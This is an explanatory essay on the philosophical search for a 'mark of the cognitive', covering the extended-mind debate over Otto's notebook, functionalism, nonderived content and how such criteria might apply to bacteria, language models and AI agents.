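# The mark of the cognitive: whether cognition requires representation, and what follows for AI minds

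## What is a mark of the cognitive, and why look for one?

A mark of the cognitive is a criterion that separates cognitive processes from all other processes. Remembering, perceiving, learning and reasoning are cognitive processes, unlike sneezing and rusting. As Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison remarked in *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2013), such lists are easy to draw up. It is much harder to say what makes a process cognitive, and cognitive science has no agreed answer. Much of the disagreement is about whether a cognitive process must involve representation, meaning that something in it stands for something else.

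The lack of an answer does little harm for familiar examples, but it begins to matter in cases like that of a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them, as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), counted the notebook's entries among the man's beliefs. Adams and Aizawa, in *The bounds of cognition* (2001), replied that the notebook is a tool and that his thinking takes place in his head.

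The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new direction. If food grows more concentrated during a run, the cell tumbles less often and the run lasts longer, so the cell gradually drifts towards the food. To do this, it must compare concentrations over time. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, food molecules that bind to the cell's receptors weaken the chemical signal for tumbling, while two enzymes add methyl groups to the same receptors or remove them. *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* reports that this system works across about five orders of magnitude of concentration, starting from about three molecules in a volume the size of the cell. The level of methylation serves as a record of conditions a few seconds earlier, and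 biologists call it a short-term memory. Is this memory in the psychologist's sense, or only chemistry that resembles it?

The newest case is the language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers usually train it further to converse and carry out tasks. When given a question, the network converts the words into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation and produces a probability for each possible next word or fragment. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The temporary values the network computes along the way are called activations. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a goal someone has set, some stored memory and tools such as a web browser or code editor.

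A language model asked for the address of the Museum of Modern Art will very likely give the right street, but opinions differ sharply on whether this involves any thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems against human abilities, describes these systems as having cognitive processes and predicts that some of those processes will have no human counterpart. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the claim that machines have already achieved general intelligence and blames that claim on functionalism, a theory of mind.

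More observation alone would not settle these cases, since everyone agrees about what the man does with his notebook. Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, examined an exchange in which Sims and Kiverstein count *E. coli* as cognitive because it acts in anticipation to keep its internal condition within bounds, while Corcoran and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can consider situations other than the one they are in. Gough noted that neither side seems to deny that the capacity favoured by the other exists, and that they differ over which capacity makes a system cognitive. Much remains to be discovered about the internal workings of language models, but a pattern of activations that tracks the location of a museum would be evidence of thought only given a view about what thought requires. And if machines do have cognitive processes that humans lack,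 we cannot find them by testing for resemblance to humans.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In the strict sense, a mark of the cognitive is a definition. Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, describes it as a set of individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for a system, state or process to be cognitive. This means that everything cognitive meets every condition, and anything that meets them all is cognitive.

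The best-known proposals do not claim to give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Adams and Aizawa offered two conditions as necessary and said they were not offering a complete theory. Their conditions can rule a candidate out, but meeting them does not show that it is cognitive. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, offered four conditions as sufficient and suspected that they were not necessary. On his account, a candidate that meets all four is cognitive, but one that fails some of them may be cognitive too.

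Rowlands gives a worked-out proposal, on which a process is cognitive if it meets four conditions. First, it transforms structures that carry information. Second, its proper function, the job it has because of its history, is to make available information that was not available before. Third, it does this by producing a representational state in a subject. Fourth, the process belongs to that subject. Rowlands drew the first three conditions from the practice of cognitive scientists, chiefly from David Marr's theory of vision. In Marr's account, the visual system starts with a pattern of light intensities on the retina, derives a sketch of edges and textures, groups these into larger shapes and regions, and arrives at a description rich enough to support judgements about objects. Each stage produces one information-bearing structure from another and makes available information that the system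 could not use before.

A telescope meets the first three of Rowlands's conditions, as does a pocket calculator. The telescope turns one mirror image into another, its function is to supply information about such things as Saturn's rings, and together with an eye and a brain it produces a perception of them. The fourth condition excludes both devices, because Rowlands also considers it necessary and holds that there are no cognitive processes without an owner. Yet this condition is the least explained of the four, since he calls ownership one of the hardest things to understand about cognition.

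### States, contents and parts

Proposed marks of the cognitive differ in whether they classify states, processes or systems. A state is a condition that something is in, such as believing that the museum is on 53rd Street. A process is a course of change, such as recalling the address. A system is the thing that has the states and undergoes the processes, such as a person, a cell or a computer. These are easy to confuse. A person is a cognitive system, but the growth of a person's hair is not a cognitive process. Similarly, someone who shows that a man and his notebook form a single system, or that a language model and its tools do, has yet to show which processes in that system are cognitive.

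A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can do so accurately or inaccurately. Rustling leaves are a sign of wind but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a belief about the wind can be false. Bistricky (2013), in *Mill and Mental Phenomena*, takes this contrast from Adams's work. Rowlands finds the same boundary inside Marr's theory. The retinal image is simply the effect of the light that struck the retina, but the first sketch the visual system makes from it is in effect a guess about the scene that may be wrong. A representation need not be like a sentence, since a mental map can be more or less accurate without being true or false.

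Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that represents something, from its content, what that state represents. When someone writes down an address, the ink is the vehicle and the address is the content. If *E. coli* represents anything at all, the vehicle is the methylation of its receptors, and the content would be something like the amount of food a few seconds ago. The ink means what it does only because people share conventions for reading and writing. Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition must involve some nonderived content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions or interpretation.

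Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever its material. Believing that it is raining, for example, is roughly being in a state that the sight of rain tends to cause, and that tends to make someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Neurons can play such a role, and in principle so can silicon or paper, so functionalism lets us take both the notebook and the language model seriously. It does not settle either case, because a role can be described in more or less detail. If only outward behaviour mattered, a program with a stored reply for every sensible conversation would count as a thinker. Adams and Aizawa think it plainly would not, and most functionalists would agree, since they care about the inner states that produce the behaviour. But a description that included every quirk and delay of human recall would exclude anything not built very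 much like a human being. A functionalist who wants a mark of the cognitive therefore has to say how much detail matters, and why.

The last distinction is between a cause of a process and a constituent, or part, of it. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms or cools, the bending switches the air conditioning, and the air conditioning changes the room's temperature. The strip and the room are coupled, meaning that each affects the other. But as Adams and Aizawa point out in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, nobody thinks the bending happens partly in the room. The room's warmth causes the process, while the strip is a working part of it. They accuse defenders of extended cognition, the thesis that some cognitive processes have parts outside the body, of inferring that something is part of a cognitive process merely because it is coupled to one. Rowlands denies that the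 defenders make this mistake and says they are arguing that something long regarded as a mere cause is really a part. To decide whether something is a cause or a part, we first need an account of the process, just as we can tell where the bending stops because we know what bending is.

### What cognition is, where it is, and whether it is mental

Adams and Aizawa concluded from this that we should first find the mark, then look for the processes that have it. Such a mark need not mention location. They think cognition happens almost entirely inside brains, but they present this as an empirical finding that could have come out differently, and they agree with Clark and Chalmers that being inside the head is not what makes a process cognitive. They compare cognition to digestion. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result, so part of their digestion happens outside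 their bodies. A biologist can say so without redefining digestion, because what digestion is and where it occurs are separate questions.

An older question in the philosophy of mind is what the mark of the mental is. Two prominent answers are intentionality, the property of being about something, as a hope is about its object, and consciousness, there being something it is like to be in a state. Adams and Aizawa assume, explicitly without argument, that the cognitive is not the same as the mental and that a cognitive process can occur without conscious experience. There are good reasons to accept this assumption. The stages of visual processing that Marr described are standard material for cognitive science, and nobody is aware of them. The assumption also lets us ask whether a language model reasons without first settling whether it feels anything. But the cognitive separates less cleanly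 from intentionality than from consciousness, because a mark that requires representation requires states that are about something. And a philosopher who thinks that nothing can mean anything to a being without experience will reject the separation from consciousness too.

The word "cognition" also has a narrow use, in which it contrasts with perception or emotion. The search for a mark concerns the broad use, which includes perception and at least some emotion.

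### How the demand arose

The breadth is partly an accident of history. Gough, following the historian Margaret Boden, traces the new science of mind to the 1950s, when much of the work was called computer simulation. The name "cognitive studies" took hold in the early 1960s, and "cognitive science" by the mid-1970s. At the time "cognition" excluded emotion, but the founders did not want to leave emotion out. They liked the word because it marked a break with behaviourism, which had tried to explain behaviour without appealing to inner states, and because it sounded less empty than "mental".

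The founders replaced behaviourism with information processing. According to Facchin, their working definition of cognition was computation over symbols, of the kind a digital computer performs. Artificial neural networks then raised the possibility of computation without such symbols. Other researchers turned to the mathematics of changing systems, to the body and its surroundings, or to prediction, and each approach brought a different idea of what cognition was. The general notion of information processing didn't help in choosing among these ideas because it was too broad. The body processes information when it regulates blood sugar, as Bistricky notes, but few people would call that cognition.

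For some decades researchers got by with this working definition, but problems arose when people applied it literally. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US Navy ship, described the whole bridge team and its instruments as a computational system that creates and transforms representations. Adams and Aizawa conceded in 2001 that if cognition is simply computation over representations, and if tools contain representations, there is a case for saying that cognition extends into the tools. They thought this conclusion wild, so they had to say what the definition had left out. Their paper made a mark of the cognitive an explicit requirement for both sides. Rowlands, who defends extended cognition, accepted the requirement and argued that the other main objections to his view all depend on whether an adequate mark can be given.

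By then the question concerned much more than notebooks. Facchin lists three things that people want from a mark: a way to tell which systems are cognitive, help in choosing among rival research traditions, and a way to settle which disciplines belong to cognitive science. Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, adds that such decisions affect public funding, since nobody should fund research into plant cognition if plants have none. Researchers had already been using the word "cognitive" for some time to decide which work belonged in the field. Gough recounts that colleagues dismissed Randall Beer's representation-free models of simple behaviour as irrelevant to cognitive science, and that Beer began calling his subject "minimally cognitive behavior", by which he meant the simplest behaviour worth a cognitive scientist's attention.

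Stipulating a definition of "cognitive" would be easy, but it would not settle what cognition is. Adams and Aizawa observe that one could decide to use the word to mean "avian", which would change what cognitive scientists study. A useful mark has to keep some connection with what people have been studying as cognition. Adams and Aizawa admitted in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that psychology had no well-established theory of what constitutes the cognitive, and that has not changed much. *Cognition spaces* (2026) still finds no agreed definition general enough for cells, swarms and AI, and reports the worry that very permissive definitions make cognition trivial. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) sets four working criteria for the simplest cases but does not offer a general definition. Some philosophers doubt that cognitive science needs a general definition at all.

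The main candidates can be read as proposals to add something to information processing or to replace it. Being a working part of a larger activity is an unusual candidate, because it presupposes that the larger activity already counts as cognitive.

| Candidate mark | Question to ask about a system |
|---|---|
| Causal explanatory role | Does one of its states play the part in explaining behaviour that a belief or a memory plays? |
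| Working part of a cognitive mechanism | Does changing this component change the cognitive activity, and does changing the activity change the component? |
| Representational content | Does it have internal states that stand for something and can be wrong about it? |
| Nonderived content | Do any of those states have their content without anyone's convention or interpretation? |
| Perception-action coupling | Does sensing guide its movement, and movement change what it senses, in a continuous loop? |
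| Acting for reasons | Does it do things because of reasons that it has? |
| Living organisation | Do its activities serve to keep a living body going? |

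## Can something outside the head be part of thinking?

The first criterion in the table, causal explanatory role, owes much of its prominence to Clark and Chalmers's 1998 argument about where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They did not set out to define cognition, but their argument depends on the view that what makes something a belief is the part it plays in explaining what a person does.

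### Turning shapes in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit gaps at the bottom of the screen. Clark and Chalmers imagine three versions of the task. In the first, a person judges whether a shape would fit by turning it in imagination. In the second, the person can either do that or press a button to turn the shape on the screen. In the third, a science-fiction version, the person can use either ordinary imagination or a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does.

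Rotating a shape in imagination is a cognitive process if anything is. The implant does the same job inside the head, so its work seems to be cognitive too. The computer carries out the same sort of computation as the implant, and it is hard to find a difference that matters between them other than which side of the skull they are on. Anyone who insists that this difference matters is assuming that thinking happens only inside the head, which is the claim in dispute.

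Two of the three cases are real. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994 that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not just to position it once they know. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is a merely pragmatic action, because the person wants the physical change itself.

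Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases what philosophers now call the parity principle. If some part of the world does a job that we would readily call part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. The principle covers only things that do such a job. It doesn't count everything coupled to a thinker as part of the thinking, which is the inference Adams and Aizawa object to.

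One objection is that a player can walk away from the computer but not from his brain. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, and conclude that reliable access is what matters. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on his belt has it whenever he needs it. Access doesn't have to be constant, since even the brain temporarily loses some of its capacities in sleep or drunkenness.

### Otto and Inga

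One could accept all this about processes and still hold that beliefs are states of the brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore compare the man with the notebook, whom they call Otto, with Inga, whose memory is normal. Both hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

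We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street. She held this belief before she recalled the address, since people aren't thinking about most of what they believe at any given moment. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional. Clark and Chalmers propose the same explanation for Otto's walk, with the notebook entry in place of Inga's stored memory.

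Clark and Chalmers think the alternative explanation takes "one step too many". On that explanation, Otto at first believed only that his notebook contained the address, and formed a belief about where the museum is only when he read it. Otto uses the notebook all day, so every explanation of what he does would need an extra clause about it. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about what her memory contains.

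They add a variant in which Otto has a physical double, Twin Otto, who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The two men are identical from the skin inwards, yet Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. Philosophers were already familiar with the idea that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person on Earth thinks about water, while their twin on a planet with a different liquid in its rivers thinks about that liquid instead. Putnam's twins behave identically, so the difference in their surroundings seems to explain nothing about what they do. The difference between the notebooks, however, explains why Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets.

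It does not follow that the notebooks contain beliefs. By the time the two men set off in different directions, they have read different addresses, so their brains are no longer alike. An opponent can say that each man formed his belief by reading his notebook, as he might by reading a street sign. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling this perception assumes that the notebook lies outside the system doing the thinking. They point to the cyborg in the film *The Terminator*, who sees his memories displayed in front of him and surely still remembers. The example weakens the objection, but each side can still give a consistent description of what Otto does.

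Clark and Chalmers treat other differences between Otto and Inga as shallow. A thief could take Otto's notebook, just as a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, much as Inga can't recall much while asleep. Otto's access is slower than Inga's, but they imagine a friend, Lucy, whose access is also slow because her brain has a poor connection to its own memory. Lucy still knows where the museum is.

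Four features of Otto's case matter to Clark and Chalmers. Otto rarely acts on a subject the notebook covers without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, he automatically trusts what he finds, and the entry is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time. Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial but are unsure whether the fourth is needed, because a person might pick up beliefs through subliminal perception.

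### Role as a criterion

We can extend this reasoning from belief to cognition in general to get a candidate mark of the cognitive. A state or process is cognitive if it plays the same role in explaining a system's behaviour as a belief, a memory or some other familiar cognitive state or process. This goes beyond what Clark and Chalmers said, since their conditions concern dispositional belief. But it captures why they thought the boundary of skin and skull was irrelevant, and it is related to functionalism.

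Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, sets out the functionalist version of the argument in order to attack it. The argument assumes that if a physical state plays the role that defines a kind of mental state, it realises that mental state, meaning that the mental state physically consists of it in that case. Some of these physical states have components outside the organism. A mental state includes all the components of whatever realises it. Therefore some mental states extend beyond the organism. The argument is valid, and its second premise is the controversial one.

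*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) argues that functionalism allows thinking to extend outside the head. On Wheeler's account, functionalists define a mental state by its relations to the inputs, outputs and other states of the system it belongs to, and that system can extend beyond the body. Traditional functionalism may seem to exclude Otto's notebook because it defines mental states partly by their relations to sensory inputs. If "sensory input" means whatever arrives at the eyes and ears, the notebook is outside by definition. Wheeler argues that this follows only from how the traditional version is worded. Following Clark, he calls the resulting view extended functionalism.

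Extended functionalism allows for cognition outside the body but doesn't show that any exists. Its main rival is the embedded view, on which thinking depends heavily on notebooks, tools and surroundings but happens inside the organism. Rupert argues that this view accounts for the same facts with less change to how we understand cognition, and that we should prefer it unless the extended view explains something more. Wheeler accepts that defenders of extended cognition bear the burden of proof.

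Adams and Aizawa are doubtful for a different reason. They conjecture that only neurons are in fact organised in a way that produces thinking, because a process as distinctive as cognition should have equally distinctive physical machinery. Wheeler replies that vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but these enzymes have unrelated sequences, different shapes and different chemistry. This refutes the general principle, because it shows that a distinctive function can have more than one kind of machinery. Whether a notebook and a hippocampus do the same job is a separate question, and answering it requires a description of the job.

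### What human memory does and notebooks do not

Rupert considers leaving that description to common sense, but finds that common sense does not count the entries in Otto's notebook as his beliefs. The sentence "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach" sounds wrong, because we don't think of memories or beliefs as things their owner can look at. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, likewise argues that functionalism based on everyday concepts does not imply that the mind extends. Clark and Chalmers anticipated such complaints. They held that we ought to use "belief" more widely than we ordinarily do, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more.

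Rupert compares this with what psychologists have found about memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, such as those of husbands and wives. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They learn these significantly more slowly than the original list because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook and read out the answers would show no such interference and no learning curve.

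Negative transfer might look like a mere malfunction, so Rupert adds an effect that helps memory. This is the generation effect, in which people remember material better when they produce it themselves. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower (1969) asked people to learn pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Some read a sentence that linked the words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while others made up their own. When later given one word and asked for its partner, those who had made up their own sentences did significantly better.

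That result disappeared when later researchers refined the method, but better evidence soon followed. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) describe the design that Slamecka and Graf introduced in 1978. Participants saw a word, the first letter of a second word, and a rule connecting the two, and had to work out the second word. In the comparison task, they saw the second word in full. They remembered words better when they had worked them out, by a large margin that was similar across several rules, in tests of both recall and recognition.

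Rupert then imagines the experiment with notebooks. The experimenter writes the word pairs in each participant's notebook, along with a linking sentence that either the experimenter or the participant made up, and lets everyone consult the notebooks during the test. Nobody seems to have run this version, but it is hard to believe that it would matter who made up the sentence, since participants would look up the pair and read it out. Rupert concludes that internal memory and external records are different kinds of thing for the purposes of explanation, and that psychology gives us no reason to group them together.

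Wheeler replies by imagining a person whose memory works well in other respects but does not show the generation effect. No psychologist would say that she had no memory. The effect is therefore just a feature of human memory, and a notebook's lack of it doesn't show that it can't serve as memory. Experiments support him, because people in some of them remembered without showing the effect. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) report that the effect appears with many materials and over delays of up to ten days, but that Graf failed to find it in one kind of recall test when the sentences made no sense. Donaldson and Bass failed to find it when all participants had to rate how closely the two words were related.

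But Wheeler's imagined person lacks only one feature of human memory, whereas the notebook lacks nearly all of them. Rupert also mentions the mathematical curves that describe how people learn and forget, and a listener's ability to follow a long conversation, which nobody could do by leafing through notes. Perhaps memory requires a good number of these effects but no particular one. A functionalist might define memory by such a cluster, much as doctors recognise some diseases by a group of symptoms, even though a patient need not have them all.

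Wheeler prefers a broader definition, on which memory is the selective storage and retrieval of information to suit the situation. Rupert thinks a definition this broad explains too little to be useful. A man who lives in a library might, in this broad sense, remember everything in it. But to explain why he gets some questions right and others wrong, we have to ask how he finds the books, and then we must again distinguish searching the shelves from searching one's memory. Wheeler answers that the broad notion is useful because it leads psychologists to study his imagined person as a case of memory in the first place. Wheeler also discusses a later version of Rupert's challenge, which poses a dilemma about kinds of cognitive state. Detailed kinds are unlikely to have instances outside the body, and it is doubtful whether science has any use for the broad ones.

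Rowlands thinks this dispute may end in a stalemate. Rupert assumes that the detailed workings of human memory set the standard for what counts as cognitive, his opponents assume a more liberal standard, and functionalists have argued about this almost since functionalism began. Rowlands also thinks the critics have misread the parity principle as saying that an external process qualifies if it sufficiently resembles an internal one. Wheeler reads it as requiring that internal and external processes be judged by the same standard, without using either as the standard for the other. On this reading, the differences Rupert lists count against the notebook only if they matter under that shared standard.

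### Sprevak's Martians

Mark Sprevak, in *Extended cognition and functionalism*, argued that functionalists are not free to choose a detailed standard. Most of them want to preserve what he calls the Martian intuition, that a creature with green slime in place of neurons could have a mind. The intuition also allows for psychological differences. A Martian's pain might fade at a different rate from ours, and its memory might show none of the effects on Rupert's list. Defining memory by those effects would therefore exclude the Martian as well as the notebook.

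Suppose functionalists define mental states loosely enough that Martians could have them. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, quotes Sprevak's example of a Martian that stores information as ink marks inside its head and makes new marks when it learns something. If those marks count as the Martian's beliefs, it is hard to see why the marks in Otto's notebook don't count as his. Sprevak concludes that anyone who accepts functionalism and the intuition that such Martians could have minds has to accept that some human cognition already extends beyond the body, not just that it could.

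So far this supports Clark and Chalmers, but Sprevak thinks the reasoning extends beyond notebooks. He imagines that his desktop computer contains a program for calculating the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future, which he has never run and doesn't know is there. He also imagines a Martian born with the same program in its head through an accident of its genes. That program is one of the Martian's cognitive processes, even if the Martian never uses it. By the parity principle, the desktop program must then be one of Sprevak's cognitive processes, which is absurd. He concludes that functionalism is in trouble because it leads to this result.

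Functionalists could give up the Martian intuition. Drayson points out that some don't need it, because they want roles that fit the best theories of human psychology, not an account of minds in general. That position is respectable, but it gives up on a general mark of the cognitive, since we can't use a criterion tailored to human psychology to judge whether a Martian or a machine thinks.

Wheeler disputes that the calendar program becomes cognitive once it is inside the Martian. A Martian can have a mind without everything in its head being part of that mind, just as a human can. If the program was not cognitive on the desk, putting it inside a skull will not make it so, because location makes no difference under the parity principle. Drayson adds that we are tempted to call the Martian's program cognitive because we imagine it working together with the rest of the Martian's thinking.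 The more closely we imagine them working together, the less the program resembles a forgotten one on a desktop. If the desktop program were just as closely connected with its owner's thinking, it might no longer seem absurd to count it as cognitive.

Wheeler also notices that people's answers depend on which example they consider first. Those who start with the desktop program picture a removable piece of software, and still see it that way when they imagine it in a Martian's head, while those who start with the Martian picture part of a working mind. Because these intuitions change with the order of the examples, they are poor evidence for either side.

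The paper *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* finds a gap at an earlier point in the argument. The question of what makes something a psychological state is separate from the question of what makes something a human belief. Human beliefs might have to connect in certain ways with consciousness or deliberate judgement, while Martians have states that connect with one another differently. The Martian's ink marks would then belong to the Martian set of states, but the marks in a human notebook might belong to neither the Martian set nor the human one.

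This seems the most promising reply, because it gives a reason for treating the two sets of ink marks differently that doesn't depend on the skull. It also shows that we need to know how Otto's notebook changes when he learns something new. If he hears that the museum has moved, the entry and any related directions on other pages stay the same until he crosses them out. Inga may revise several beliefs at once without trying. But people often fail to notice that one of their beliefs undermines another, so the difference may be only one of degree.

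### Cognitive bloat

The calendar program is an example of what philosophers call cognitive bloat. If notebooks can hold beliefs, it is hard to explain why libraries, telephone directories and the Internet can't. Clark and Chalmers expected their conditions to prevent this. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail several of them unless its user was unusually dependent on computers, skilled with them and trusting, but many people now fit that description.

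Rupert had made the point with directory enquiries, the telephone service that gives out other people's numbers. Anyone with a phone can easily reach the operator, calls when they need a number, and accepts the answer without question. If constant use, easy access and trust were enough for belief, nearly every adult would have a true belief about every listed stranger's number. To avoid this, Clark and Chalmers need the condition they were unsure about, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past.

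Rupert thinks Clark and Chalmers concede too much with this remedy. Conscious acceptance happens inside the organism, so whether an outside record counts as a belief now depends on the boundary that was supposed not to matter. Clark and Chalmers can accept that, since they say only that some parts of some beliefs lie outside the organism. But Rupert argues that if a person has to consciously accept every entry in the notebook, it is more natural to say that the person uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of the person's mind.

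Sprevak objects to all such restrictions because internal cognition often fails to meet them. The visual system uses information about eye position that the person cannot consult, and people don't automatically endorse what they imagine. If we don't require these things of processes in the head, it is unfair to require them of processes outside it. Drayson replies that Clark and Chalmers offered their conditions as features of dispositional belief, not of everything cognitive, so it doesn't matter that imagination fails a test for belief. But Drayson acknowledges that this reply leaves much to do. Anyone who wants to extend perception, imagination or reasoning beyond the body has to supply a suitable test in each case, and the internal examples have to pass it.

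Most of these replies draw on some prior idea of which roles are cognitive. Wheeler acknowledges this and calls for an account of the cognitive that does not mention location. He wants science to provide it, whereas Clark would rely on everyday judgement because he doubts that the mechanisms cognitive scientists study have enough in common. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, concludes that the parity principle cannot be applied without an independent mark of the cognitive, but that having such a mark would make the principle unnecessary, because we could apply the mark directly to the notebook.

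Causal role is still useful despite this difficulty, since the case of Otto gives us a fairly definite test for one kind of state. Drayson also points out that parity does not commit anyone to functionalism as a complete theory of mind. One can hold that playing a certain role is good evidence that something is a belief, unless there is reason to think otherwise, without holding that the role is what belief is. The test is quite plausible as evidence, but it is incomplete as a definition until someone says which roles count.

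### What the criterion asks of an artificial system

An artificial system that replies "53rd Street" when someone asks where the museum is has not yet met the standard that Otto is supposed to meet. That standard requires a state that is present before the question, is available when it matters and guides more than one kind of action. The same state should help explain why the system plans a route to 53rd Street, suggests a café nearby and corrects a visitor who says 51st.

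As the case of Twin Otto suggests, an investigator could test this by changing only the stored address and seeing whether the plans, suggestions and corrections all change to match. If only the answer to the original question changed, the state would be playing a much smaller role than a belief does. If everything changed together, the state would be doing a good part of what Inga's memory does for her.

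Investigators would also have to choose the level of detail before looking at the results, since a machine with perfect recall would fail any test that required the generation effect. Wheeler thinks the right level may differ from one capacity to another. Artificial neural networks, for example, tend to cope well with damage and noisy information, possibly because of how their small units interact. If cognition requires such robustness, the fine detail matters, although it doesn't have to be human or inside a head.

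The trust condition is harder to apply to machines. Otto accepts the information in his notebook without checking it, and a machine could treat stored information the same way, acting on it directly instead of handling it as a report that might be false. But anyone who also requires past conscious acceptance, so that a telephone directory does not count as part of the mind, must decide whether a machine is conscious before applying the test to it.

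Any test must also specify which system it applies to. Rupert argued in 2004 that AI research did not support the extended view. The builders of a medical program want it to be able to diagnose any patient, and they do not treat the patient and the program as one intelligent system. An AI agent that keeps its notes in a file is a less clear case, because the file may help explain what the agent does from one day to the next.

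Some people might still doubt that a system that passed was thinking. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) argue in *Extensive enactivism* that functionalism without representation provides no substantive mark of the cognitive, although they themselves deny that cognition fundamentally involves representation. Wheeler explains in *The Revolution will not be Optimised* that extended functionalism changes where the machinery of thought can be, but is compatible with the orthodox view that this machinery works by building and using representations. Otto's notebook entry is itself a representation, though its content depends on people's conventions.

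## Must a cognitive process have content of its own?

Adams and Aizawa give two reasons for denying that Otto's notebook holds any of his beliefs. The first is that a cognitive process must involve nonderived content, while the notebook's content depends on people's conventions. The second is that a cognitive process must work in a distinctive way, which they think science has so far found only in brains.

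### Where content comes from

If the content of a thought does not come from convention, it must have some other source. Adams and Aizawa later wrote that a cognitive state has its content because it satisfies natural conditions that do not depend on any other state with content.

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for a state to have content of its own. For Fred Dretske, an internal state means that something is present if the state's function in the system is to indicate that the thing is present. For Jerry Fodor, roughly, a mental symbol means "cow" if cows cause it to occur, and if anything else that causes it, such as a horse on a dark night, does so only because cows do. Ruth Millikan appeals to natural selection. Adams and Aizawa take these philosophers to agree broadly that cognition involves nonderived content and to disagree only about what such content is.

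A system could meet their condition even if the content that roses are red were spread over its whole state, with no part that stood for roses. So the condition does not require separate internal symbols, let alone a language of thought, whose symbols combine like words.

One argument for the condition appeals to a regress. Daniel Dennett has at times suggested that people have beliefs because someone else interprets them as having beliefs. Suppose Mike's beliefs depend on Ike's interpretation. Ike's interpretation also has content, and if that content depends on a third person's interpretation, we need a fourth person, and so on. Some content must be nonderived to stop the regress, and then there is little reason to deny that Mike has nonderived content too. If Ike is instead responding to a real property of Mike, Mike seems to have had the content already.

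The regress shows at most that there is nonderived content somewhere, not that every cognitive process involves some. To support the stronger claim, Adams and Aizawa rely partly on examples such as the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers stumble over it because they have a complete sentence by the word "barn" and then find a word left over. (It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) Adams and Aizawa say that the reader's language system must have formed a hypothesis about the sentence and then revised it, and that a hypothesis has content. Some psycholinguists prefer to treat this kind of processing as purely formal. The example doesn't refute them, since a program can also abandon one analysis and try another, and we can describe this without calling the first analysis a hypothesis.

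The condition is strict. The shapes that turn on the screen when a Tetris player presses the button are the actual shapes to fit together, not representations of them, so what happens on the screen has no content of the required kind. Adams and Aizawa also imagine that psychologists have discovered the program of the mind and run it on a computer, which multiplies 347 by 957 through exactly the steps that some person uses. They hold that the computer still lacks cognition unless its states also meet the conditions for nonderived content, whatever those turn out to be.

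### Euler circles

Euler circles are overlapping circles that show how classes are related. If one circle stands for dogs and another for pets, the overlap stands for pet dogs. Clark pointed out that people can imagine such circles while solving a problem. The overlap's meaning surely comes from convention, yet imagining the circles can be part of thinking. Some cognitive states therefore seem to have derived content, which is content that depends on something like a convention.

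In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has confused circles on paper with mental images of circles. Convention explains what the overlap on paper means, but the image in someone's head may get its meaning in the same natural way as an image of a tree. Similarly, a flashing red light means by convention that something is overheating, but it does not follow that a driver's thought about the light has its content by convention.

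Clark could answer that nobody would have such images if the convention had not come first. Adams and Aizawa treat this as a fact about the images' history. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but that doesn't make the content of those images conventional. An event may be necessary for a thought to arise without determining the thought's present content.

They also argue that mental content is not conventional. To set up a convention, people have to pick out the thing that will carry the meaning, as when a community decides that a yellow flag will signal surrender. Nobody can pick out brain states this way. Jones may tell us that she wants to go to a certain restaurant, but we do not know which state of her brain carries that desire. Adams and Aizawa accept that this could change if people gained enough access to one another's brains.

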